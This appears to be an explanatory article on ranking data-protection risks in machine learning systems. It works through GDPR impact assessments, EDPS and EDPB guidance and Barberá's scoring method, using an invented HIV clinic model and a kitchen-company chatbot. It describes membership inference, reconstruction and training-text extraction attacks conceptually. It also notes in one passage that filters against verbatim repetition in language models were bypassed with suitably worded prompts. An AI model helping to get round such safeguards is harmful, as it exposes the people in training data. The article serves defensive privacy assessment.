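# Data protection risk assessment for machine learning systems: ranking threats by feasibility, success and severity

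## How a threat becomes a ranked risk

Data protection risk assessment identifies how a use of personal data could harm the people it describes, how likely and how serious each harm would be, and which harms to deal with first. Machine learning systems derive their rules from examples, which makes them harder to assess than an ordinary database. Training leaves traces of those examples in the model, and someone who sees only the model's answers can sometimes work back to the training records. The assessor starts by listing threats, meaning ways the system could expose or misuse personal data. A threat becomes a risk once the assessor has judged its likelihood and severity, which determine its rank.

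European organisations do this largely because EU law requires it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides why and how to process personal data (the "controller") must match its safeguards to risks "of varying likelihood and severity" for people's rights and freedoms, and must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where a high risk is likely. The GDPR does not define risk, but Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act, shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. Under either law, an organisation therefore needs to know both how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Duties under the AI Act grow with the level of risk, and *Risk levels*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters as an example of systems with few or no duties.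 It is less clear whether risk has to be expressed as a number. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), starts from the tension that the Act's definition implies quantities while risks to fundamental rights call for qualitative judgement.

### Where the personal data sit

A hypothetical HIV clinic holds 10,000 records, one for each patient, and every patient has HIV. The clinic uses these records to train a model that predicts who will miss an appointment. Partner clinics send a patient's details to the model through an interface and get back a prediction with a confidence score, such as 0.93 for "will miss".

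The training table holds personal data in plain form. The model file holds traces of them in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each query contains a patient's details, and each answer is a statement about that patient. (With a chatbot, the input is a prompt, into which people may type anything about themselves or others.) The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists the same four places as needing protection in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025): training data, inputs, outputs and the model itself.

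The EDPS recommends logging calls to an interface to catch abuse, and the clinic would be wise to do so. But the log then becomes another store of health data, one that is easy to forget, and it covers partner clinics' patients who never appeared in the training table. In *Privacy in the Age of AI*, Billiris, Gill and Bandara (2025) sorted the privacy risks described in 45 studies into 19 kinds, and found that 20 of the studies describe leaks through logs and usage records.

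### The main attacks

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the way models often behave differently on records from their training data than on new ones. An attacker who has the person's record submits it to the model and checks the returned scores for unusually high confidence, a typical sign that the record was in the training data.

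In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to fill in a sensitive field. Someone who knows a patient's age and postcode might try to work out whether the patient's file mentions drug use. A correct guess does not always mean training data have leaked. Shokri and colleagues point out that a model that has learned a real correlation in the population allows the same guess about people whose records the developer never had.

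In a reconstruction attack, the attacker goes further and tries to recover training records, or parts of them, from the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning how researchers rebuilt neural networks' training examples from the networks' parameters. It also describes an experiment in which the attacker already had every training record except the one they were trying to recover.

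Extraction of memorised text affects language models, which sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. An attacker can try to extract any memorised text or look for one particular secret. *SoK*, a systematic review of privacy attacks (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), classes both as reconstruction. The clinic's model returns only a prediction and a score, so an attacker cannot extract text from it.

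Ordinary data theft involves no machine learning. An intruder copies a table from badly secured storage, or a debugging page that nobody switched off exposes more data than it should. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training chapter for data protection officers, gives the example of an aggrieved former employee whose password still works.

The term "model inversion" appears in many threat lists, but authors use it for different attacks. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) treats it as another name for attribute inference. NIST uses it for attacks that produce a typical example of a class, such as an image resembling the training images, and adds that these attacks cannot directly reconstruct the training data. The EDPS uses it for the recovery of sensitive information about individuals from a model's outputs. Some of these attacks harm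 a particular person much more than others, so an assessor who finds the term in a checklist should write down what the attacker would learn.

Three threats to the clinic are enough to compare methods on:

- **Threat A**: an employee of a partner clinic uses membership inference to check whether an acquaintance's record was in the training data.
- **Threat B**: someone who has obtained the model file reconstructs patient records from it.
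- **Threat C**: someone steals the training table from storage.

Threat A works even though the model predicts nothing about HIV. All the training records came from people with HIV, so learning that someone's record is among them reveals their diagnosis. Threat B, rebuilding the table, is useful only to an attacker who has the model file but not the table. This could happen because the file may be shared more widely than the table, for instance with a supplier or a partner that wants to run its own copy.

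### Four quantities behind the ranking

For each threat, the clinic has to estimate whether anyone will try the attack, how feasible it is, how often it would succeed, and how severe the harm would be. Risk assessment methods often combine some of these estimates.

The likelihood that anyone will attempt an attack is the hardest part to quantify. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general security manual from 2012, bases this judgement on an adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, over a stated period such as the next year. Past incidents are a weaker guide to attacks than to accidents because, as Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls the route to it. Research attention is not a reliable guide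 either. Billiris and colleagues counted membership inference in 40 of their 45 studies and unauthorised access to data in only 7, although entries such as unprotected storage overlap with the latter. These counts reflect what researchers write about, so they are no evidence that partner employees probe models more often than thieves look for data tables.

An attack is feasible to the extent that the attacker has the access, knowledge, time and equipment it needs. Security researchers distinguish "black-box" access, where the attacker can only send queries and read answers, from "white-box" access, where the attacker holds the model and can inspect its parameters. The partner's employee in Threat A already has black-box access through their job, but also needs the acquaintance's details in the format the model expects. Threat B needs white-box access, which the clinic would give to every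 partner if it installed the model on their computers.

Success probability is how often an attack achieves its aim once someone carries it out. It usually comes from experiments, and an experimental figure holds only for the conditions of the experiment. In the work that NIST describes, the attacker knew all the training records but one, so a high success rate there would be weak evidence of how often a thief with the clinic's model file and none of its records would succeed. An assessor can use such a result, but then has to lower the feasibility rating of Threat B, because hardly anyone will ever know all the records but one.

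Severity depends on what the attacker learns and about whom. Salem and colleagues note that successful membership inference has the same consequences whether the attacker had black-box or white-box access. Rating an attack as more severe because it is technically impressive confuses its sophistication with the harm it causes.

A severity rating depends on whose harm is counted. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, found that older lists of software risks mostly cover risks to the organisation. In one list of twelve risks, only one concerned the software's effect on users, society or the environment, and in another of sixty-four, only two concerned users. Data protection law measures severity by the harm to the people the data describes. The EDPS quotes a recital from the EU institutions' equivalent of the GDPR that mentions discrimination, damage to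 reputation and loss of confidentiality, all of which can follow when an HIV diagnosis is disclosed. NIST's sample scale includes harm to individuals, but its "High" level describes such harm as death or life-threatening injury. On that wording, a disclosed diagnosis would normally rate no higher than "Moderate" for the patient.

### What happens when one quantity is missing

This example uses invented figures to show how much each quantity affects the risk score. Among 1,000 clinics identical to this one, 500 have a partner's employee who tries Threat A within a year. The employee has what the attack needs in 80% of those cases (400 clinics), and the attack works in 10% of these (40 clinics). Severity is scored from 0 to 10 and here covers both the depth of the harm and the number of people affected. Multiplying 40 by a severity of 4 gives a risk score of 160.

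| Threat | Someone tries | Feasible for that person | Succeeds | Clinics harmed per 1,000 | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: membership inference | 50% | 80% | 10% | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| B: reconstruction | 10% | 20% | 30% | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| C: theft of the table | 40% | 10% | 90% | 36 | 10 | 360 |

Based on all four quantities, the clinic should deal with theft first, then membership inference, then reconstruction. If the assessor leaves out any one quantity and multiplies the other three, the order changes.

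| Quantity left out | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 48 | 360 | C, A, B |
| Whether anyone tries | 320 | 480 | 900 | C, B, A |
| Feasibility | 200 | 240 | 3,600 | C, B, A |
| Success probability | 1,600 | 160 | 400 | A, C, B |
| Severity | 40 | 6 | 36 | A, C, B |

Leaving a quantity out amounts to assuming it is the same for every threat. That can be reasonable, for example when the clinic compares two attacks that the same employee could run through the same interface, but it is not reasonable for threats as different as these three. Qi and colleagues report that security specialists tend to model the worst case instead of estimating frequencies. This is close to the row without "whether anyone tries", because it assumes that someone will attempt the attack. In the clinic's case, that assumption moves reconstruction above membership inference, even though five times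 as many clinics face an attempt at membership inference.

Some of these reversals are narrow. Without severity, Threat A leads Threat C by 40 clinics to 36, and raising the feasibility of theft from 10% to 12% would put theft back in front. Real estimates are rarely accurate to within two percentage points, so an assessor would have to treat the two threats as tied.

Keeping the quantities separate also shows the effect of a control, which is any measure that lowers likelihood or severity. If the clinic encrypts the training table and the feasibility of theft falls from 10% to 2%, the score for Threat C drops from 360 to 72. The new score is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the control in place. Threat A, which encryption doesn't reduce, now ranks first at 160. To reduce Threat A, the clinic could stop returning confidence scores, which would remove the attacker's most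 useful signal, although NIST notes that some membership inference attacks need only the predicted label.

The figures will also change afterwards. NIST's manual describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a safeguard by changing their timing, target or method. A thief who finds the table encrypted may look for the model file instead, and the 10% in the first column for Threat B would then be too low.

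### Ordinal scales and the risk matrix

Few organisations have percentages like these, and most use words. A scale such as low, medium, high is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but no fixed distance between them, so "high" is more than "medium" but can't be called twice as much. The steps can also be uneven. NIST's sample scales pair each word with a range of scores out of 100, and "Moderate" runs from 21 to 79 while "High" covers only 80 to 95. In NIST's manual, "likelihood" is a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a statistical probability.

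Words cannot be multiplied, so assessors look up the result in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each pair of likelihood and severity levels. The EDPS reproduces this one:

| Severity | Likelihood: unlikely | Likelihood: low | Likelihood: high | Likelihood: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
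| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

The EDPS introduces the matrix with the formula "Risk = Likelihood x Impact", but the ratings in the matrix do not follow it. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 4, a very high likelihood of very limited harm and an unlikely but very significant harm both score 4, yet the matrix rates the first "Medium" and the second "Very high". The matrix gives severity more weight than likelihood, and at the top level of severity, likelihood makes no difference to the rating. This is a defensible policy for harm to people, but someone who reads a rating off the matrix may not notice that they have adopted it.

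The choice changes the clinic's ranking. Suppose the assessor rates the likelihood of Threats A and C as "Low" and of Threat B as "Unlikely", and rates severity as "Significant" for A and "Very significant" for B and C. Threat A is then a "High" risk, and B and C are both "Very high". Reconstruction, which ranked last by a wide margin in the calculation with percentages, now ties for first with theft. If the assessor had judged its severity one level lower, it would have been "Medium" and ranked last again. The EDPS leaves these judgements to each organisation and does not rate the likelihood or severity of the risks it lists, because it considers them too dependent on context.

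NIST's manual adds a step in which the assessor rates how likely someone is to start the attack and how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started. One table combines these two ratings, and a second combines the result with impact. Feasibility is not rated separately. The attacker's capability can affect both likelihood ratings, so a careless assessor may count it twice.

If the clinic reads its invented percentages as scores on NIST's scales, the likelihood of an attempt is "Moderate" for Threats A and C and "Low" for B. Multiplying feasibility by success gives the chance of harm after an attempt, which is 8%, 6% and 9% for A, B and C, all "Low". The first table combines these two ratings into an overall likelihood of "Low" for each threat. The second table then gives a risk of "Low" for all three, whether the clinic sets the impact at "Moderate" or "High". In the EDPS matrix, the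 same threats came out as "High", "Very high" and "Very high".

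## The GDPR impact assessment, applied to a customer chatbot

A controller records its judgements of likelihood and severity in the DPIA, which it has to finish before the processing begins. Article 35(7) of the GDPR lists four things that every DPIA must contain:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes
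- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks, including safeguards and security measures

Ranking threats belongs to the third item, but a good ranking cannot justify a project that fails the second. If the HIV clinic could predict missed appointments just as well from booking times alone, it would have no reason to train a model on medical records, however well it protected them.

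If the risk would still be high with the measures in place, Article 36 requires the controller to consult its data protection regulator before processing the data.

Article 35(3) lists three kinds of processing that always require a DPIA. One is large-scale processing of "special categories" of data, which include health data, so a clinic with 10,000 patient records would almost certainly need a DPIA. Some regulators use another name for it, such as the CNIL, whose page is titled *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*.

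### The EDPB's template

Controllers in the EU now have a draft standard form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection regulators and is separate from the EDPS. It adopted the form on 10 March 2026, along with instructions for filling it in, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026).

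Both documents are consultation versions and were open for comment until 9 June 2026. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), organisations do not have to use the template, but all the national regulators were to start adopting it after the consultation, either as their only standard or as a "meta-template" that their own forms would follow. The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. In September it announced final guidelines on how the GDPR fits with the Digital Services Act, and in November final recommendations on corporate rules for data processors, but neither announcement mentions a final DPIA template.

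For each threat, the controller first records how it could happen, where it comes from and how it would affect people. Threats that exist even when everything works as designed go in one table. At the clinic, receptionists might keep offering the worst appointment times to patients whom the model marks as "will miss". Accidents, faults and attacks, including Threats A, B and C, go in a separate table. The EDPB gives staff who exceed their authorised use as an example of a risk source, which fits the partner's employee in Threat A.

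Each threat then gets a row in the risk table, with columns for likelihood, severity, "modulating factors", the resulting risk level, and a discussion of whether that level is acceptable. Modulating factors are circumstances that raise or lower likelihood or severity, such as a very large number of people, highly sensitive data, or patients who depend on the controller. An assessor could easily count the same fact twice. For example, the clinic might rate severity as very high because the records reveal HIV, then raise the risk level again because the data are sensitive.

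If a risk is unacceptable, the controller lists further measures and notes whether each is planned, partly in place or fully in place. It then fills in a second table with the residual likelihood, severity and risk level. The first table shows what the EDPB calls "inherent risk", which here already accounts for the measures the controller planned from the start, although the term usually means the risk before any controls. If the clinic always intended to encrypt its training table, for example, the risk without encryption never appears on the form.

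The form ends with the controller's decision to abandon the processing, approve it, approve it on conditions or consult the regulator. Consultation is for a controller that cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level but still wants to pursue the project. National law may also require consultation for some public-interest work, including in public health.

The EDPB leaves most of the judgement to the controller. It does not fix how many levels a scale should have (it notes that two to five are common), what "high" means, or how much risk is acceptable. The controller chooses a method and describes it on the form. The explainer links to DPIA guidance for only 17 of the 31 national regulators it lists. The EDPB comes closest to a fixed rule in a footnote, where it warns that a risk may be unacceptable because the harm would be extremely serious, even if unlikely. A regulator need not accept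 the controller's result. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35.

### Barberá's method for language models

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) offers a method that fills many of these gaps for large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The EDPB commissioned the report through its Support Pool of Experts and published it in April 2025, but the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect the EDPB's position. Barberá presents the method as an addition to a DPIA, not a replacement for one.

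The assessor begins with a diagram of how data move through the system, and looks for six warning signs:

- a purpose that could seriously affect people, such as deciding on loans
- sensitive data
- large-scale processing
- vulnerable people
- poor data quality
- weak security

A group that includes engineers, privacy staff and, if possible, users then compares the diagram with a list of eleven risks:

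1. insufficient protection of personal data, which could lead to a breach
2. treating training data as anonymous when they can identify people
3. unlawful use of personal data for training
4. unlawful use of special categories of data, or of criminal records, for training
5. outputs that harm people's fundamental rights
6. no human involvement in important decisions
7. failure to grant people their data protection rights
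8. unlawful reuse of data for a new purpose
9. keeping data too long
10. unlawful transfers to other countries
11. collecting more data than necessary

Most of these risks are breaches of a legal duty, whereas the clinic's three threats are attacks. All three attacks would fit under the first risk, "insufficient protection", so the clinic could not rank them against each other if it gave each item on the list a single rating. Barberá describes the list as a starting point and tells organisations to ask what else could go wrong. The clinic would have to split the first item into separate attacks before rating them.

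#### Probability

Barberá uses "probability" where other authors use "likelihood". The probability levels are "Unlikely", "Low", "High" and "Very high". A group can agree on a level directly, or it can score seven criteria from 1 to 4.

| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of use | Once a year or less | Daily or continuous |
| Exposure to high-risk scenarios | No sensitive or high-stakes use | Highly sensitive or critical setting, such as healthcare |
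| Historical precedents | No similar failures in comparable systems | Frequent and significant failures |
| Environment, such as political instability or gaps in regulation | Stable, with no effect on the system | Severe and constant effect |
| System robustness | Many safeguards and backups | No safeguards, or frequent failures |
| Data quality | Accurate, unbiased and complete | Significantly inaccurate, biased or incomplete |
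| Human oversight | Highly trained and effective staff | Untrained or ineffective staff |

The assessor averages the seven scores, weighting some more heavily if there is reason to. An average of 1.0 to 1.5 means "Unlikely", 1.6 to 2.5 "Low", 2.6 to 3.5 "High" and 3.6 to 4.0 "Very high". There are small gaps between these bands. For example, seven scores that add up to 11 have an average of 1.57, which falls between "Unlikely" and "Low" unless it is rounded.

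None of the criteria directly measures whether anyone will try an attack, whether they have the access it needs, or how often it works. Precedents and robustness come closest. The other five mostly describe the system and its surroundings, so they tend to get the same score for every threat. They can help compare a risky system with a safe one, but are much less useful for ranking threats to a single system.

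#### Severity

Severity also has four levels: "Very limited", "Limited", "Significant" and "Very significant". Barberá takes their definitions from the Spanish data protection regulator. "Very significant" harm is irreversible and affects, for example, fundamental rights, special categories of data or particularly vulnerable people. Most of the same harms count as "Significant" if they are reversible. There are eleven criteria for severity.

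| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Can set the level alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right affected, and fit with its legal limits | Law often restricts the right, and the use clearly complies | Absolute right, or a use outside lawful limits | Yes |
| 2. Nature of the data | Public or not sensitive | Most sensitive data and special categories | Yes |
| 3. People affected | Not vulnerable | Highly vulnerable, such as children or persecuted groups | Yes |
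| 4. Purpose | Clearly legitimate and proportionate | Unlawful, unclear or disproportionate | Yes |
| 5. Scale | Fewer than 100 people | More than 100,000 people | Yes |
| 6. Context | Does not make the harm worse | Makes the harm profoundly worse | No |
| 7. Reversibility | Quick and easy to reverse | Irreversible | Yes |
| 8. Duration | Minimal | Permanent or indefinite | Yes |
| 9. Speed | Gradual, with time to intervene | Too fast to intervene | No |
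| 10. Transparency and accountability | Clear and effective | Entirely absent | No |
| 11. Knock-on effects | None | Severe and widespread | No |

Averages convert into levels by the same bands as before, but the final severity is always the highest score among the seven criteria marked "Yes", which Barberá calls stoppers. This rule is meant to prevent an average from hiding a grave harm. For example, a permanent disclosure of someone's genetic data should not be rated "Limited" just because it happened slowly and the company was open about it.

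If the highest stopper always sets the level, the average never matters, and neither do the scores for context, speed, transparency and knock-on effects. An assessor could easily miss this, and an organisation could spend time debating four scores that cannot change the outcome.

The last step is the risk matrix. Barberá's matrix is the same as the one in the EDPS guidance, which credits it to an earlier report by Barberá. A risk with "Low" probability is rated "Medium" if its severity is "Limited", "High" if "Significant" and "Very high" if "Very significant".

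### The kitchen company's chatbot

Barberá demonstrates the method on an invented company that sells kitchen equipment and wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot uses a ready-made language model, adapted to the company's own data and hosted in the cloud. Customers log in to ask questions, and the system adds relevant information from the customer database to each question before the model answers. The company is still designing the system, so it has few test results and no feedback from users.

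The group finds three of the six warning signs: a large customer database, data that nobody has checked for accuracy, and personal data that may go to a country with weaker protection. Barberá considers this enough to start a DPIA. The group picks eight of the eleven listed risks and gives each a set of fictitious scores.

| Risk | Probability average | Severity average | Highest stopper |
|---|---|---|---|
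| Data breach | 2.14 | 2.27 | 3 |
| Training data wrongly treated as anonymous | 2.29 | 2.09 | 3 |
| Harm to fundamental rights | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3 |
| Failure to grant data protection rights | 2.14 | 2.00 | 3 |
| Unlawful reuse | 2.14 | 2.18 | 3 |
| Keeping data too long | 2.14 | 1.82 | 3 |
| Unlawful transfer | 2.14 | 1.82 | 3 |
| Collecting too much data | 2.14 | 1.82 | 3 |

For example, the data breach has seven probability scores of 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, 3 and 2, which average 2.14, or "Low". Its severity scores average 2.27, which would be "Limited". But two of the stoppers, the right affected and the number of people, score 3, so the severity is "Significant" and the matrix gives "High".

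The other seven risks are also rated "High". Their probability scores match those of the data breach except for historical precedents, where the group gives 4 to wrongly anonymised training data, 2 to harm to fundamental rights and 3 to everything else. The remaining six scores add up to 12, so the average would have been between 1.86 and 2.29, and the probability "Low", whatever the group entered for precedents. Severity was also fixed, because the first stopper, the right affected, scores 3 for all eight risks. Without the stoppers, every risk would have had "Limited" severity and a "Medium" overall rating.

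The company therefore knows it has eight high risks but not which to tackle first. It could break the tie using the averages, which would put the data breach first on severity. Barberá doesn't suggest this, and because the scores are fictitious, the differences between them mean little.

#### What counts as acceptable

Next, the company compares the risks with its own acceptance criteria. Some criteria are absolute, such as accepting no risk that could lead to a breach of data protection law. Others set numerical limits: the risk of re-identifying someone must stay below 1%, errors in a dataset must not exceed 5%, and membership inference and model inversion must succeed less than 1% of the time. The company checks the attack rates through its own tests and, for sensitive data, also through outside audits.

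Only these thresholds give an attack's success rate a defined role in the case. Barberá recommends using test results to judge probability where they exist, but gives no rule for turning a measured success rate into one of the seven scores. If the company's tests showed membership inference working 10% of the time, that would far exceed the 1% threshold, yet the risk's probability could still be rated "Low". The threshold also needs a definition of success. An attacker who tosses a coin for each person will be right about half the time, so 1% can't simply mean the share of correct guesses.

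#### Controls and residual risk

The company decides it can't avoid the risks, pass them on or accept them, so it has to reduce them. Barberá matches controls to each stage of the data flow. The company encrypts what customers type, asks only for information it needs, and warns them not to share anything confidential. It limits who can call the chatbot's interface and how often, restricts database searches to approved records, and filters the answers for sensitive details. It also sets deletion dates for stored data and checks that deleted records are gone from backups. Barberá recommends differential privacy against membership inference, which adds controlled noise so that no single person's record has much effect on the result.

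The company then rates the risks again. Probability is still "Low", severity has dropped to "Limited", and the matrix gives "Medium", which Barberá describes as "not yet acceptable".

The drop in severity is hard to explain. A "Limited" rating requires every stopper to score 2 or less, and Barberá gives no new scores. Encryption and access limits mainly make a leak less likely. They do not change which right is at stake, and they may not keep every leak below 1,000 people, the limit for a score of 2 on scale. An organisation that copies this step into its own DPIA should be able to name each score that changed and the control that changed it.

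Barberá's first suggestion for the remaining risk is to lower its probability with stronger preventive controls, but these might not lower the average score enough. For six of the eight risks, precedents and frequency of use each score 3, and exposure and environment each score 1. Security controls affect none of these four scores. Even if the company achieved perfect robustness, data and oversight, the total would be 11 and the average 1.57, which falls between two probability bands. If the company rounds up, the probability is "Low" and the risk stays at "Medium" for as long as the chatbot is in regular use. If it rounds down, the probability is "Unlikely" and the risk becomes "Low", which is probably acceptable.

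Other suggestions include monitoring, an incident response plan, and insurance. Insurance would cover the company's losses but wouldn't help a customer whose data had leaked, so it shouldn't lower a severity rating in a DPIA. The company could also decide that "Medium" is within its tolerance after all and document why. It would not have to consult the regulator, because that duty applies only when the residual risk is high.

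### Why the EDPS leaves out the ratings

The EDPS guidance of November 2025 covers how to find risks and choose controls. It leaves each organisation to rate the risks and decide which are acceptable, because both depend on context. It also says that the measurements needed for a numerical assessment are often hard to collect.

The severity of membership inference depends on context. Learning that someone's record helped to train the kitchen company's chatbot reveals little more than that they were a customer. The same attack on the clinic's model reveals that they have HIV. A general rating for membership inference would be wrong for at least one of the two systems.

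The EDPS separates some threats that Barberá's list combines. One EDPS entry covers models whose outputs disclose training data, through attacks such as membership inference, and another covers the storage of training data and breaches. Threat A belongs to the first and Threat C to the second. Threat B is harder to place because its attacker works from the model file rather than the outputs, although the EDPS warns elsewhere that someone could steal the model.

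To reduce disclosure through outputs, the EDPS recommends using less personal data, replacing exact values with broader ones (such as an age with an age bracket), adding noise, or training partly on artificial data. It warns that artificial data can also be vulnerable to membership inference, so an organisation should combine them with other measures. For stored data, it recommends encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.

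The EDPS also lists a technique that stops a language model from repeating its training text word for word. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025), in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, are much less confident about this kind of filter, citing research in which it failed to prevent leaks of training data because attackers could easily get round it with suitably worded prompts. A controller that relied on the EDPS list alone might rate the filter as effective when it does little against a determined attacker. To fill in the effectiveness column of the EDPB's template, the controller needs evidence about the particular control, which a mention in official guidance doesn't provide.

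### What organisations lack

Barberá and Popa-Fabre wrote their study for the committee that oversees Convention 108, the data protection treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. They used interviews and questionnaires to ask model developers, companies that use the models, security testers, regulators and researchers how they manage privacy risks. Barberá and Popa-Fabre acknowledge that the sample is less representative than they wanted, so the findings show what kinds of problems exist but not how common they are across the industry.

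Most of the organisations knew about leaks, re-identification and memorised data but did not formally estimate the probability or severity of the privacy harms. Few had a structured way to do so. Some went straight to controls without an assessment. When the organisations tested models, they mostly used standard performance benchmarks with no privacy criteria.

Barberá and Popa-Fabre also criticise the available tests. Automated benchmarks usually check one task at a time under controlled conditions, so they miss memorised training data and problems that emerge over a long conversation. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the system, can expose serious weaknesses, but the results depend on the testers' imagination and are hard to repeat. Few tools produce a meaningful estimate of likelihood or severity. Companies that rent a model are even worse off, because they often can't see its training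 data, documentation or detailed test results. The kitchen company could easily have this problem with its ready-made model.

The study found no systematic method for setting thresholds of acceptable risk either. The kitchen company's 1% limits are one invented company's choices, and Barberá does not derive them from a standard or from evidence about harm. Barberá and Popa-Fabre propose pilot projects in real organisations, which could produce benchmarks such as an acceptable level of re-identification risk. They base their proposed framework partly on Barberá's earlier report and say the framework still has to be proven in practice.

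These findings weaken the case for leaving ratings entirely to each organisation. Even experienced organisations reported struggling to assess effects on privacy, dignity and autonomy, and asked regulators for help. The EDPS is right that it can't rate a risk without knowing the system, but it could publish criteria, or examples with written reasoning, as Barberá does. Such help has limits, since a full set of criteria and scores in her case produced eight identical ratings.

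### The clinic's threats in the grid

Barberá wrote the criteria for language models, but they don't depend on language, so the clinic can apply them to its prediction model. The scores below are invented.

Six of the seven probability scores are the same for all three threats and add up to 14. Partners use the model every day (4), healthcare is Barberá's example of a highly sensitive setting (4), and the environment is stable (1). The system is fairly robust (2), the records are accurate (1) and the staff are moderately well trained (2). For the seventh score, precedents, the assessor gives Threat A, membership inference, a 2 because few cases are known outside research. Threat B, reconstruction from the model file, gets a 1 because the assessor knows of none. Threat C, theft of the training table, gets a 4 because thieves have often stolen health records.

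The stoppers make a severity rating of 4 hard to dispute for all three threats. A person's HIV status is health data (4), many people with HIV face stigma (4), and nobody can take back a disclosed diagnosis (4). The number of people affected scores lower, since Threat A exposes one acquaintance (1), Threat B perhaps a few hundred patients (2), and Threat C all 10,000 (3). But a lower score for scale doesn't reduce the rating once another stopper has reached 4.

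| Threat | Probability average | Probability | Severity average | Highest stopper | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: membership inference | 2.29 | Low | 2.91 | 4 | Very significant | Very high |
| B: reconstruction | 2.14 | Low | 3.09 | 4 | Very significant | Very high |
| C: theft of the table | 2.57 | High, if rounded up | 3.27 | 4 | Very significant | Very high |

Barberá's definitions place Threat A above "Significant", even though it exposes one person at a time, because the harm is irreversible and concerns a special category of data. This is reasonable for the person whose diagnosis gets out, who is not helped by the safety of the other 9,999 patients, but it is less useful for deciding what the clinic should fix first. If the averages decided severity, all three threats would be "Significant", and theft would rank first at "Very high", with the other two at "High".

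Threat B's placing is the hardest to defend. It is rated "Low", barely below Threat A, even though hardly anyone has the model file, because the clinic has nowhere to enter that fact in the criteria. If the group agreed on a level directly, it could choose "Unlikely", which Barberá defines as having no evidence that the risk has ever materialised. The criteria also treat accurate data as a reason to expect fewer problems, which makes sense for wrong predictions but not for theft, since a thief would presumably prefer accurate records.

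At the top severity level, likelihood does not affect the rating. If encrypting the training table only made theft less likely, it would not change the rating for theft, although it sharply reduced the score when the clinic used percentages. With the rating unchanged, the clinic would have to consult its regulator before starting, or give up the project.

To lower the rating, the clinic has to change what an attacker would learn. It could replace patients' names in the training table with codes and store the key elsewhere. A stolen copy would then be less revealing, though a thief might still recognise someone from their age, postcode and appointment dates. For Threat A, the clinic could train the model on records from patients with and without HIV, so that learning that someone's record is in the training data would no longer reveal a diagnosis.

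## The French regulator's test of whether a model holds personal data

The GDPR may not apply to the clinic's trained model, although the clinic has so far assumed that it applies to everything it assesses. The GDPR covers information about an identified or identifiable person. Under recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or anyone else to identify them. If nobody could identify a person in the training data from the model by such means, the model is anonymous and the GDPR does not cover it.

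Under the French regulator's test, a model falls outside data protection law altogether if every attack on it is hard enough, whereas a ranking would only move those attacks down the list. Severity is not part of the test, so a model trained on HIV records has to meet the same standard as one trained on saucepan orders.

Even if its model were anonymous, the clinic would need a DPIA, because its training table and its partners' queries contain patients' details. But it could give a supplier the model file without treating the file as patient data. Developers that trained a model unlawfully have more to gain from anonymity. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if they then make the model anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use. Regulators therefore have good reason to check claims of anonymity.

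### What has to be unlikely

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether models trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered in its opinion that they do not always do so, and that regulators must decide case by case. Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data, such as a model that imitates one person's voice. The clinic's model makes predictions about new patients, so it could be anonymous. But the EDPB warns that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model wasn't designed to reveal them.

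Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of both of these events is "insignificant":

- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

This must hold for "any data subject", so the clinic's model would fail the test if it protected 9,990 patients but exposed ten with unusual records.

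The EDPB's "likelihood" covers both feasibility and success probability. The factors that regulators may consider include:

- the training data, the model and the training method, including how unusual the records are
- who can use the model, and under what legal safeguards
- what other information an attacker could use to identify someone
- how much time and money it would take to get that information
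- the technology available now, and how it is developing

The controller has to consider several possible attackers, including itself and people who were not meant to have the model. A public model may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use, because an unknown number of people can attack it in unknown ways.

Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. The EDPB therefore tells regulators to look at how the developer chose its data, removed personal details, trained the model and limited its outputs. Ideally, the controller's documentation includes:

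- any DPIA, or the reasons for not doing one
- advice from the data protection officer
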